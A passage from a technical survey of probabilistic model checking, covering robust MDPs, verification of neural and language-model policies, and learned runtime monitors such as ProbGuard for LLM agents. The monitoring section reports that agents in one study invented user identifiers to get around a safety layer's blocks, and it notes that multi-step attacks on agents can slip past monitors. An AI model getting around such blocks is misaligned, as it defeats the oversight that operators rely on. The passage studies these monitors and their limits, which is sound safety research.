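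If nobody has seen a crash on some route, the interval for the probability of a crash includes 0, so the transition may not exist. The graph searches that find outcomes that are certain then have no single graph to search. The usual definition of an interval MDP therefore requires a positive lower bound for every transition that might occur, though Suilen and colleagues point to methods from statistical model checking that avoid this requirement.

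### When uncertain numbers depend on each other

The robust Bellman equation finds the worst case for each state and action separately. This is correct only if the uncertain numbers are independent, so that the worst values can all occur together. This assumption is called *rectangularity*, because independent ranges for two numbers form a rectangle. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that interval MDPs satisfy it by definition.

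Suppose the crash ranges exist because a cleaner is working on one of the two routes, and the engineer does not know which. If the cleaner is on the short route, the crash probabilities are 0.15 for short and 0.005 for long. If the cleaner is on the long route, they are 0.05 and 0.02. The policy that chooses short with probability 0.2 then has a worst case of 0.061 instead of 0.082. The robot can choose short with probability 0.154 and stay within the 5% limit, using 6.76 units of energy. The interval model, which in effect allows for a cleaner on both routes at once, required 7.63 units.

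Treating dependent numbers as independent only adds combinations to the set, so it never hides a danger. But it can make a safe robot look unsafe or use more energy than it needs.

Modelling the dependence exactly takes a lot of computation. Badings (2025), in *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, notes that most problems become NP-hard without rectangularity, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. With independent, convex ranges and discounted costs, evaluating a policy takes only polynomial time, and the best policy needs neither memory nor randomness. If the ranges are linked across states, the best policy may need both. Memory helps because the robot can learn from experience. For example, several bad tries on one route suggest the cleaner is there.

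In a middle case, the numbers depend on each other within a state but not between states. Randomising can help here, but only if nature must fix the probabilities before seeing which action the robot has drawn. In a small example from Suilen and colleagues, the robot can guarantee an expected reward of 75 if nature cannot see the action, but only 55 if it can. The first assumption fits the cleaner, who takes up a position before the robot decides, while the second would fit a person who reacts to the robot's choice.

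Grand-Clément's 2026 lecture notes, also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain why independence between states makes such a difference. Once the robot's policy is fixed, finding the worst-case probabilities is itself an ordinary MDP problem, in which each action is a choice of probabilities for the current state, so all the usual algorithms apply. If the sets are also convex, the best robust policy is an ordinary optimal policy for the MDP in the set that has the worst-case probabilities. An engineer can inspect that MDP and judge whether its probabilities are plausible in combination.

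Two other forms of uncertainty fit some data better than intervals. An L1 model limits the total difference between an action's true and estimated distributions, rather than each probability separately. A multi-environment MDP is a finite list of complete models, such as one for each possible position of the cleaner. It keeps all the dependencies, but the robot doesn't know which model applies, so the problem resembles a partially observable MDP.

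### Formulas with unknowns

Parametric model checking keeps the unknown numbers as symbols and returns a formula. If the corridor robot always chooses long, crashes with probability p at each try and returns to the start with probability s, the results are

crash probability = p / (1 − s) and expected energy = 4 / (1 − s).

The engineer can put new estimates into the formula without running the model checker again, which suits a robot with a small computer. Several transitions can also share a symbol, so the formula preserves dependencies between them that intervals would lose.

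The derivatives of the formula show which estimate matters most. At p = 0.01 and s = 0.5, an error of 0.01 in p changes the crash probability by 0.02, while the same error in s changes it by only about 0.0004. The energy result does not depend on p, but an error of 0.01 in s changes it by about 0.16 units. An engineer worried about crashes should therefore use the next test runs to measure p. Badings uses such derivatives in large models to reduce the data needed for learning.

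For the field robot, with a completion rate c and a loss rate ℓ, the probability of eventually being lost is ℓ/(c + ℓ). The fault and recovery rates do not appear, so measuring them more precisely would tell the engineer nothing about this risk. They do affect the mean energy, which is

(100 + f(5 + 40/r)) / (c + ℓ)

for a fault rate f and a recovery rate r. Questions with a deadline are harder, since their answers involve exponentials. Calinescu and colleagues state that current tools can produce formulas for continuous-time properties only if they do not depend on behaviour up to a fixed time.

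Parameters can also stand for design decisions, such as a speed or the number of retries. *Parameter synthesis* is then the problem of deciding whether some setting meets the requirement under every policy. Even for policies without memory or randomness, this problem is NP-complete for a fixed number of parameters and harder otherwise.

If the engineer knows how likely the parameter values are, planning for the worst case may be needlessly strict. Suilen and colleagues describe a drone whose transition probabilities depend on the weather. Historical records give a distribution over weather conditions, so the engineer can estimate the probability that the drone flies safely on a random day. Software can draw days from the records and check the model for each. If a fixed policy meets the requirement on all of 299 independently drawn days, the engineer can be 95% confident that it does so on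 at least 99% of days, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

The answer also depends on when the drone chooses its policy. If it can see the weather before take-off, it can use the best policy for that day. Otherwise, a single policy has to work in all conditions, and that policy is usually harder to compute and gives a lower probability of success.

### An underwater robot that updates its model

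Zhao and colleagues applied their two rate estimators to an underwater robot that inspects the chains holding floating wind turbines in place. If marine growth hides a chain, the robot tries to clean it with a water jet. The mission covers six chains arranged in a hexagon. The robot repeats the check before every cleaning attempt.

The CTMC follows the mission chain by chain. The robot inspects a chain, which is either clean already or needs cleaning. If the robot decides to clean, three events compete:

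- the cleaning succeeds;
- it fails, after which the robot prepares to try again or moves on;
- the robot causes catastrophic damage to the chain or to itself.

A plan is a list of yes/no decisions on whether to clean each remaining chain, so each plan gives its own CTMC. Inspecting, travelling, preparing and cleaning all use energy. The robot looks for a plan that meets three requirements:

1. The probability of damage is at most 5%, written `P<=0.05 [ F "damage" ]`.
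2. The expected energy to the end of the mission is at most the energy left.
3. Among the plans that meet both limits, it cleans as many chains as possible.

Failed attempts can occur many times, so the robot treats them as regular events and updates their rate using a range of Gamma priors. It treats damage and successful cleaning as one-off events. The rates for inspection, travel and preparation are fixed. The estimators use the observations to compute a range for each uncertain rate. PRISM-PSY, a model checker for interval CTMCs, then uses these ranges to compute ranges for damage and energy.

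The prior for failures was weak, equivalent to only 10 to 20 time units of observation. With a prior rate of 0.0163 and a weight of 10 units, one failure in the first 10 units raises the estimate to (0.163 + 1)/20 = 0.058, so a single failed attempt can change the plan.

The expert was much more confident about the rate of damage. The prior put about 88% of its probability on rates below one or two hundred-millionths and 10% on rates up to about ten times higher, but it set no upper limit for the remaining 1% to 2%. According to the published formula, this remainder adds up to about 0.008/t to the upper bound after t time units without damage. At t = 100 that is 0.00008, thousands of times higher than the most likely rates under the prior. Early in a mission, whether the 5% limit is met therefore probably depends much more on the small part of the belief that the expert left open than on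 the part the expert was sure about.

In one simulated mission, the robot needed three attempts at chain 3. Four chains were left, and the robot considered only plans that clean the current one, which gave eight plans:

| Attempt at chain 3 | Plans within both limits | Plan chosen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all eight | plan 1, clean all four chains | failed |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | plan 3, clean three | failed |
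| 3 | 4 to 8 | plan 5, clean three | succeeded |

Before the second attempt, plans 2, 3 and 5 tied for the most chains, and the robot picked one at random. The set of plans shrank because each failure used energy and made cleaning look less reliable, so the robot had to expect more attempts and more chances of damage. If no plan had been left, it would have skipped the chain. By the time it reached the last chain, it had cleaned three, skipped one and found one that needed no cleaning.

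Skipping a chain protects the robot but leaves work for another mission. The requirements include no penalty for leaving work, so the robot skips a chain whenever cleaning it would break a limit, even if sending a second robot would be riskier overall.

The study used only a simulator. It shows that the method can run during a mission and that its plans respond sensibly to failures, but not that the priors would suit a real chain in moving water. It also leaves open how the robot should detect a change in a rate, for example when the current strengthens. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a method that does this and restarts the estimation.

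Computing time limits how far the method scales, because each additional chain doubles the number of plans and the time needed to check them. With 20 chains, the robot would have to check more than half a million plans before cleaning the first one. Almost all of the computing time is spent on the interval model checker rather than the estimators. A search that discards poor plans early might help. So might including the choice to clean or skip a chain in the model itself, so that one computation covers all plans.

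### Several models that depend on each other

In many systems, an uncertain number in one model is computed from another model. The coat-dressing robot of Calinescu and colleagues needs four models. A CTMC, with rates estimated from timed trials, gives the probability that the arm picks up the coat within 90 seconds. One DTMC describes the classifier that monitors the person, and another is used to choose between two classifiers. The choice between dressing slowly and quickly is modelled as a partially observable MDP because the robot cannot directly observe whether the person is comfortable.

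The ULTIMATE software reads the models and a list of which result supplies each parameter. It determines the order of the computations and calls PRISM, Storm or other programs for each step. Estimates from data are either averages or the results of Bayesian updating.

Two models may each depend on the other's result. In another of the case studies, a motion sensor detects more when the lights are bright, and the lights become brighter when the sensor detects something. Suppose the sensor detects an object with probability d = 0.5 + 0.4h, where h is the share of time with bright light, and the lighting model gives h = 0.2 + 0.5d. Solving the two equations together gives d = 0.725 and h = 0.5625. ULTIMATE obtains such equations by parametric model checking when it can. Otherwise it searches numerically for values consistent with both models. Three of the five case studies contained such a circular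 dependency, and checking any of the listed sample properties took at most about three seconds on a laptop.

ULTIMATE passes single values from one model to the next, so the uncertainty in the estimates is lost. If ten trials of picking up a coat gave nine successes, the dressing model receives 0.9, although the 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 0.997. If a result only rises or only falls as a parameter increases, the engineer can find the result's range by running the whole set of models once with each end of the parameter's interval. With several uncertain parameters, this takes one run for each combination of ends. If the result can both rise and fall, its worst value may occur between the ends.

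## Checking a trained policy or a language model that chooses the actions

The methods so far search for the best or worst policy. Often the policy already exists, because an engineer has trained a neural network to drive a robot or wants a language model to pick each action. If the environment is a known MDP, software can compute how likely that policy is to fail. The next section covers methods for agents whose environment nobody has modelled in advance.

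### Building the induced chain

A neural network does not come with a table of its decisions, but it gives an answer for any single state. COOL-MC, a tool that connects policies to Storm, builds the induced chain from such answers:

1. It asks the policy for its action in the initial state.
2. It looks up this action in the MDP and adds the possible next states with their probabilities. It ignores all other actions.
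3. It repeats both steps for each new state until no new states appear.
4. It passes the finished chain to Storm, which computes the required probability.

Suppose the corridor robot starts with 8 units of battery, and a trained network chooses the long route with 8 or more units left and the short route otherwise. COOL-MC would first query the network at 8 units, and the network would choose the long route. If that attempt leads back to the start, 4 units remain and the network chooses the short route. After another return, 2 units remain and it chooses the short route again. After a third return, the battery is empty. These three queries are enough to build the whole chain, in which the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.91, crashes with probability 0.07 and is stranded with probability 0.02. COOL-MC never queries the network at 6 units, because the robot never has 6 units left under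 this policy.

This can save a lot of work in large models. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, points out that the chain may be small enough to check even when the full MDP is not. The paper applies COOL-MC to a model of sepsis treatment built from about 17,000 patient records, and finds that a trained policy based its decisions mainly on earlier doses rather than on the patient's changing condition.

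The construction works for any type of policy because it uses only the actions the policy chooses, not its internal structure. According to *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), an observer cannot tell two policies apart if their induced chains are identical. A decision tree, a small network and a language model therefore get the same verification result if they choose the same actions.

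A stochastic policy has to supply the probability of each action instead of a single action. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) combines these probabilities with the MDP's transition probabilities, as in the earlier formula for induced chains.

### When the policy picks an impossible action

A network can choose an action that is unavailable in the current state. When this happens, COOL-MC takes the first available action in alphabetical order. *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (Klauck, 2022) instead sends the run to a special "stalled" state, so that the mistake shows up in the result.

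The two rules can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose a network always outputs "long" and the robot starts with 6 units. After one failed try it has 2 units left, which is too little for the long route. Under COOL-MC's rule the robot then takes the short route, and its crash probability is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.06. Under Klauck's rule it stalls, and its crash probability is 0.01. Only the second result meets a 5% crash limit, although under Klauck's rule the robot fails to arrive half the time. Because the results differ, the real robot has to follow the same rule as the check.

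### One answer per state, no memory, no chance

The tool needs an answer for every reachable state. Klauck measured 1 to 4 milliseconds per answer for a small network, so a million states would take about an hour at most. A language model that needs one second per answer would take more than 11 days.

The policy must also choose its action from the current state alone. A language model that sees the whole conversation may choose differently after each history. If every step has three possible outcomes, 20 steps can produce about 3.5 billion histories, each of which would need its own state. Recurrent neural networks have the same problem because they carry an internal memory from step to step. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore samples the memory contents that can occur and gives statistical error bounds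 instead of an exact result.

Language models also normally draw each word at random, so the same question can get different answers. If the tool records only one answer, the chain describes a policy that the agent may not follow next time. Fixing the random seed makes the answers repeatable, but the result then applies only to that seed. A tool with access to the probabilities of the possible answers could include those probabilities in the chain, as with any random policy.

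### Five small language models

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, by Dennis Gross, Helge Spieker and Arnaud Gotlieb, extended COOL-MC to language models in October 2025. The policy they check has three parts. An encoder I turns the state into a prompt, the language model f answers it, and a parser O extracts an action from the answer:

π(s) = O(f(I(s))).

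The result applies to all three parts together. Rewording the prompt creates a different policy, which needs a new check. If the parser finds no valid action, it can use a default action, which then counts as the policy's decision.

They used three tasks:

- In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice with four holes. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.33 and otherwise slips sideways. The check computes the probability that it falls into the water.
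- In the taxi task, the car must not run out of fuel. The prompt contains its position, its fuel level and the location of the gas station, but nothing about passengers.
- In the stock market task, a trader buys, sells or holds, and must not lose all its money and stocks.

For comparison, they trained a neural network for each task by *reinforcement learning*, in which the network learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The table gives the failure probabilities.

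| Policy | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls in | Stock market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

On Frozen Lake, four of the language models did barely better than an agent that picks its direction at random, which falls into a hole with probability 0.986.

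Mistral's agent scores a perfect 0 without ever reaching the goal, since its chain has only four states and the goal is six moves from the start. The number of states and transitions fits an agent that always tries to go up from the top row. Such an agent bumps against the edge or slides sideways, so it stays in the top row, which has no holes. A better formula, such as `P>=0.8 [ !"water" U "goal" ]`, would require the agent to reach the goal as well as avoid the water. The zeros for the stock market may be misleading in the same way, because a trader who never buys anything cannot go bankrupt.

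The taxi results also show less than they seem to. Each language model's chain has exactly as many transitions as states, so every state has a single successor and one test drive would have given the same answer. The trained network's chain has 252 states and 507 transitions, so its taxi met random events. The likely reason for the difference is that only the trained network served passengers, and the language models' prompt did not mention them. DeepSeek-R1 gave two invalid answers in a chain of six states, so its 0 is partly due to the fallback rule.

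Nearly all the computing time was spent waiting for the models to respond. Llama took 678 seconds for the 691 states of its stock market chain. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb wanted to show that such checks are feasible and did not try to find good prompts, so the table is a poor guide to what language models can do.

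### Newer models

Later models are much more capable, and one recent experiment avoids the slow answers by having them write a small neural network that chooses the actions. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro a prompt containing the PRISM model of the task and the required property. The models wrote all the network's weights as plain numbers, and COOL-MC then checked the network.

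Each model wrote three networks for each of three tasks: Frozen Lake, the stock market and a taxi that has to complete two jobs. All 18 networks achieved the best possible probability at the first attempt. On Frozen Lake, the best possible probability of reaching the goal is 0.822. The 2025 reinforcement learning policy, which fell into a hole with probability 0.18, was close to this optimum if it reached the goal on all its other runs. The task descriptions are public, so the models may have seen them in training.

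The check still found failures that other measures missed. Two of the six taxi networks had probability 0 of completing a third job, which the other four could complete. In another test, the taxi had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then edited the weights to match more of the optimal actions. This raised the share of states with an optimal action to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. One more edit, guided by the model checker's result, repaired the network.

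This can happen because wrong actions have no effect in states the policy never reaches, but a single wrong action in a state that every run passes through can make every run fail. A high score on individual decisions is therefore weak evidence that whole missions will succeed.

The same caution applies to *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026), which asked language models questions about seven MDPs, such as which action is best in a given state, and graded the answers against Storm's exact results. Qwen3.5 answered 85% correctly and Gemma 4 31B 70%, compared with 51% for random answers. On Frozen Lake, Qwen3.5 named an optimal action in 55% of cases in one round and 73% in another. These figures match 6 and 8 right answers out of 11, the number of cells where the agent has to make a decision. Both rounds therefore probably asked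 about the same cells and got different answers, even though the researchers had set the model to always choose its most likely next word. If a hosted model's answers vary like this, there is no single induced chain to check.

Researchers can also check individual decisions without a model of the environment. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) gives the example of proving that a robot never drives forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, as long as sensor noise stays within a given bound. Such a proof covers a whole range of inputs, but it does not give a probability for a mission as a whole. Exact methods can also take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

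### Policy predicate abstraction

Some policies can reach too many states to check one by one, or can start from any of a vast number of states. *Policy predicate abstraction* handles these cases by grouping states. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extended the method from answering yes/no safety questions to calculating bounds on the failure probability.

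The groups come from *predicates*, which are simple conditions on the state's variables, such as "charge below 8". States that satisfy the same predicates form one group. For each group, a constraint solver finds every transition that the policy takes from at least one state in it. The analysis then assumes that an adversary picks among these transitions at every step. The adversary can do everything the real system can and usually more, so the highest failure probability in this smaller model is never below the true one.

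The robot with 8 units of battery shows how the bound improves. Its true crash probability is 0.07.

| Predicates | Upper bound on a crash |
|---|---|
| crashed | 1 |
| crashed, at the goal | 0.125 |
| crashed, at the goal, charge below 8 | 0.0725 |

With one predicate, the start and the goal are in the same group, so the adversary can make the robot try the short route forever. Adding the second predicate lets the robot reach the goal, but the adversary can still pick the short route on every try. The third predicate separates the states in which the network outputs "long" from those in which it outputs "short", so the robot has to take the long route on its first try.

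If the limit is 8%, the third bound proves the policy safe. If it is 5%, the software looks for a set of failing runs whose total probability exceeds the limit. Two runs are enough here, because the robot can crash on the first try, with probability 0.01, or return to the start and crash on the second, with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The software then checks that the policy would really take these runs and that they can begin in the same state. If both checks pass, the policy is unsafe. Otherwise, the software adds a predicate that rules out the false alarm and starts again. With finitely many states, this process always ends in a verdict.

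Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 combinations of task and network, with a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory for each. In the block-stacking tasks, blocks sometimes drop onto the table, and too many blocks there count as a failure. In the transport task, a truck carrying more than one package may drop one. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. These are some of the results:

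| Task | Neurons per layer | Bounds on the failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 h |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4.0 h |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 8.7 h |
| Transport | 16 | 0.10 to 1 | limit reached |

The software narrowed the bounds to within 0.05 in 16 of the 32 cases. In ten of these, the policy failed with probability 0.95 or more. The lowest upper bound for any policy was 0.19, so the experiments do not show how long it would take to prove a failure probability as low as 1%.

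The solver has to handle a non-linear constraint for every hidden neuron, so language models are far too large for it. Vinzent and colleagues also translated the networks into the input languages of five general model checkers, including Storm and PRISM. Only one of these attempts finished. It took 180 seconds, while their own software took less than 80 on the same case. The comparison did not include COOL-MC, which runs the network outside the model checker.

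### Sampling runs

*Statistical model checking* simulates many runs of the policy in the MDP and counts the failures. The simulator keeps only the current run in memory, so the number of states hardly matters. The method also works for policies that have memory or act at random, because the simulator only has to run the policy.

The Okamoto bound introduced earlier shows that 18,445 runs are enough to estimate any probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues calculated in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) that the Clopper–Pearson method needs at most 9,701 runs for the same precision and confidence. They also found that many tools use unsound statistics. Only two of the ten tools they surveyed used a reliable method for probabilities by default when the user sets the margin and the tool chooses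 the number of runs.

Klauck applied sampling to networks that steer a car around a racetrack on a grid, where each command fails with probability 0.2. The check estimated the crash probability from each starting position, with the same margin and confidence. This probability was mostly below 0.1 on two of the three maps but exceeded 0.25 over large areas of the third. The check also showed that, between 70,000 and 90,000 rounds of training on one map, the probability of reaching the goal from an area near the start dropped below 0.25. The average reward rose slightly over the same period, so an engineer who looked only at the average would have kept the later network.

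The main weakness of sampling is that it can miss rare failures. If a policy fails once in 100,000 missions, 18,445 runs have a 17% chance of including at least one failure. An estimate of 0 with a margin of 0.01 is then correct, but the margin is too wide to check a limit of 0.0001. Supporting that limit would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, by the earlier calculation for crash-free tries.

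Rare, high-cost outcomes can distort estimates of average cost. Budde and colleagues tested a chain whose mean cost depends on an outcome with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. With 500 runs, the usual 95% interval contained the true mean in only 39% of experiments, roughly the chance that the outcome occurs at least once in 500 runs.

Sampling also requires a rule for every choice in the MDP. The policy makes the agent's choices, but the MDP may contain others, such as what a person in the corridor does. Klauck's software picks among these with equal probability and warns the user. The result is an average over arbitrary behaviour, which can hide a dangerous case, as in the earlier example of the coin-tossing corridor robot. When COOL-MC leaves such choices open, it builds a smaller MDP instead of a chain, and a model checker can compute the worst case. Policy predicate abstraction includes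 the worst case from the start.

Some runs never end, so a simulator has to stop at a step limit, which Klauck set at 10,000. It would follow Mistral's agent along the top row of the lake until that limit, while the induced chain shows at once that the agent cannot reach the goal. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) points out that simulation alone cannot prove that a policy reaches its target with probability 1, because a necessary transition may be too rare to appear in the samples. The proof becomes possible if the engineer knows a lower bound on every non-zero probability in the model.

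### Which method to use

| Situation | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable answers without memory, and few enough reachable states to ask about each | Induced chain | The probability itself, including rare failures |
| Small network, too many states or starting points, or choices by others | Policy predicate abstraction | Upper and lower bounds for the worst case |
| Policy with memory or a very large model, where a margin of about 0.01 is acceptable | Sampling | An estimate with a stated confidence |

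For a language model, the choice between sampling and building the induced chain usually depends on how long the answers take. If each answer takes a second and a mission has 50 steps, 18,445 runs take almost 11 days. When the answers are repeatable and depend only on the state, the software can store and reuse them, so sampling never needs more answers than building the chain does. For Frozen Lake, either method needs only 11 answers, and the chain gives the exact probability.

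It makes sense to sample a few dozen runs before trying anything slower. The abstraction software took many hours to analyze some of the block-stacking networks that fail with probability 0.95 or more, and a short simulation might have revealed the failures in seconds. But those probabilities are for the worst starting state, so a tester would have to try a variety of starting states.

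## Monitoring an agent with a model learned from its traces

The methods in the previous section start from an MDP of the agent's environment. Usually nobody has written one for a program that reads e-mail, edits files and calls other software, but its operators have logs of earlier runs. Several tools published since 2025 learn a Markov model from such logs and consult it while the agent works, so that someone can intervene before anything goes wrong.

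### From recorded runs to a warning

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor of this kind. It first appeared in August 2025, and a revised version followed in 2026. One of their examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method has six steps:

1. An expert chooses predicates, here "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for ten minutes".
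2. Software turns every recorded situation into a list of truth values, such as (true, false, false). Each list that can occur becomes a state, so three predicates give at most eight states.
3. It counts how often each state follows each other state. In the example, the logs contain 184 transitions from the state with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen. In 31 of them the agent turns the stove on, which gives a probability of 31/184 = 0.168.
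4. It *smooths* the counts by adding 1 to every transition that the expert considers possible, including those that never occurred.
5. PRISM computes, for each state, the probability of never entering an unsafe state, `P=? [ G !"unsafe" ]`.
6. While the agent works, the monitor looks up this probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold.

The monitor can intervene by halting the agent, asking a human a question or adding a warning to the agent's prompt. For example, if the probability of staying safe is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, the monitor adds a warning with the rule at risk, the current state and the transition that causes the concern. After a warning, the agent still chooses its next action.

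The model does not change during a run, so the software can do step 5 in advance and store the results. A PRISM query took 430 ms on average, while looking up a stored value took less than 50 ms with 32 states. For an agent that never stops working, the query must be about staying safe for a limited time, because the probability of staying safe forever is 0 once every state has some path to an unsafe one. Smoothing makes such paths common.

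Smoothing matters most for events missing from the logs. Suppose the logs cover 30 missions of a corridor robot that always chose long, with 60 tries, 30 returns to the start, 30 arrivals and no crash. The true crash probability is 2% per mission, so 30 missions pass without a crash with probability 0.98³⁰ = 0.55. The raw counts give a crash probability of 0. After smoothing, a try ends in a crash with probability 1/63 and at the goal with probability 31/63, so a mission ends in a crash with probability 1/32, or 3.1%. If one of the 30 missions had ended in a crash, the smoothed estimate would be 6.3%, so a single crash decides whether the robot appears to meet a 5% limit.

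### What the predicates leave out

If a robot chooses the long route twice and then the short one, its probability of avoiding a crash is 0.954 at the beginning, 0.928 after one return to the start and 0.875 after two. With a threshold of 0.9 and a predicate for "has returned twice", the monitor warns just before the robot switches to the short route. Without that predicate, all visits to the start share one state, so the software computes 0.954 for every visit, however many runs it learns from, and the monitor never warns. That figure is correct as an average over all missions but too high for missions in which the robot has returned to the start.

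Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantees cover errors from limited data but not errors from badly chosen predicates.

The choice of predicates also depends on what the logs contain. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which replays recorded attacks on language-model agents, concludes that the content of the trace matters as much as the specification language. Many of these attacks consist of individually harmless steps. If a log records that the agent sent an e-mail but not which file it attached, no predicate can distinguish a harmless message from a leak. The agent's reasoning is mostly hidden too. According to *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), a monitor can observe only a language model's outputs and limited internal signals, such as probabilities.

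### Early warnings in traffic

Wang and colleagues first tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. They used seven simulated scenarios that end in a traffic violation or a collision, and learned each model from 30 runs. The table gives the average warning time in seconds.

| Scenario and rule | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
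|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2, stop at a red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| 3, no collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| 4, stop at a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| 5, stop at a red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| 6, no collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| 7, yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

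The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold where the monitor also flagged every safe run. A monitor that always raises the alarm gives the longest warning possible, so this figure doesn't show that the monitor can predict violations. The results at a threshold of 0.3 are more meaningful because there were no false alarms. The seven warning times there range from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, and three are under a second. One check takes about 0.1 seconds, so a warning of 0.01 seconds would arrive after the violation.

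A threshold of 0.3 is also very lenient, since the monitor raises no alarm until the predicted risk of a violation exceeds 70%. A 5% risk limit would need a threshold of 0.95, and the monitor would then flag every safe run, as it already does at 0.7. This is probably because the models are learned from scenarios designed to provoke violations. In a left-turn scenario, for example, the model predicts a 47% risk of collision for a slow car with nobody ahead. Such a model may still rank situations by danger, but its probabilities don't apply to ordinary traffic.

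Wang and colleagues compare ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close quantities such as speed and distance are to breaking a rule. At its most sensitive setting, REDriver warned earlier than ProbGuard at 0.3 in three scenarios, later in two and at the same time in two. They report no false alarm rate for REDriver, so the comparison does not show which monitor is better.

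### Halting or re-prompting a household agent

In the second test, GPT-4o mini, a small and now old language model, carried out simulated household tasks. The software again learned from 30 runs per task.

| Response to a warning | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
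| halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Halting at 0.9 reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent then completed only about one task in ten. Without a monitor, the percentages of unsafe and completed runs add up to 100%, so each run apparently counts as one or the other. With halting at 0.9 they add up to 13%, so the monitor stopped about 87% of the runs. Stopping the same share at random would have left about 5.3% of runs unsafe and 7.7% completed. The monitor did better than chance, but most of the reduction in unsafe behaviour came from stopping so many runs.

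Re-prompting was more useful than halting at 0.5 because it gave fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks. Its completion rate of 47.74% is 80.4% of the rate without a monitor, though Dantas and colleagues in one place give 80.4% as the completion rate itself. They rate the evidence for ProbGuard's early warnings as very uncertain because it comes from one study in narrow domains.

A warning also changes the agent's behavior. The software learned the model from runs without a monitor, and after an alert the agent may do things that never occurred in those runs. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of two language models on simulated customer-service tasks in which a safety layer blocked up to 94% of the forbidden actions. In most settings, fewer than 5% of the tasks ended both safely and correctly, mainly because the agents invented user identifiers to get around the blocks. An operator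 who uses a monitor should therefore also log the monitored runs and learn a new model from them.

### How many runs a learned chain needs

Wang and colleagues also calculate how many traces are needed to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the predicted probability is within 0.1 of the true one. The number is between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks, depending on the task, and between 185 and 1,016 for driving, under a weaker guarantee. They used 30 traces in both cases and say they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful, not to certify the models. Even with enough traces for the guarantee, an error of up to 0.1 would be too large to check a 5% limit.

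The numbers differ so much because some chains magnify small errors. The earlier robot crashes with probability 0.0005 at each step and reaches its goal with the same probability. If the crash probability is estimated as 0.001, the predicted probability of ever crashing rises from 0.5 to 0.67, an error more than 300 times the error in the estimate. A chain's *conditioning number* limits this magnification, and the required number of visits to each state grows with its square. The conditioning number was between 1 and 481 for the household models but between 10 million and 100 million for driving, where the car stays in the same abstract state in more than 99.9% of control cycles.

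With such conditioning numbers, the bound for smoothed counts cannot be met, so Wang and colleagues use raw frequencies for driving. The guarantee then covers only the one probability that the monitor computes, and transitions missing from the logs get probability zero. If a rule has no deadline, an engineer could instead count only changes of state, as in the embedded chain of a CTMC. Intervals for the estimated probabilities would at least show how uncertain each prediction is.

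### AgentGuard and the best possible chooser

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025), published a month after ProbGuard, learns an MDP and keeps updating it while the agent works. The MDP includes the agent's actions, which ProbGuard's chain leaves out. Developers list the states and actions in a configuration file and insert a call in the agent's code to log each transition. A background process updates the transition counts, writes the model in the PRISM language and passes it to Storm.

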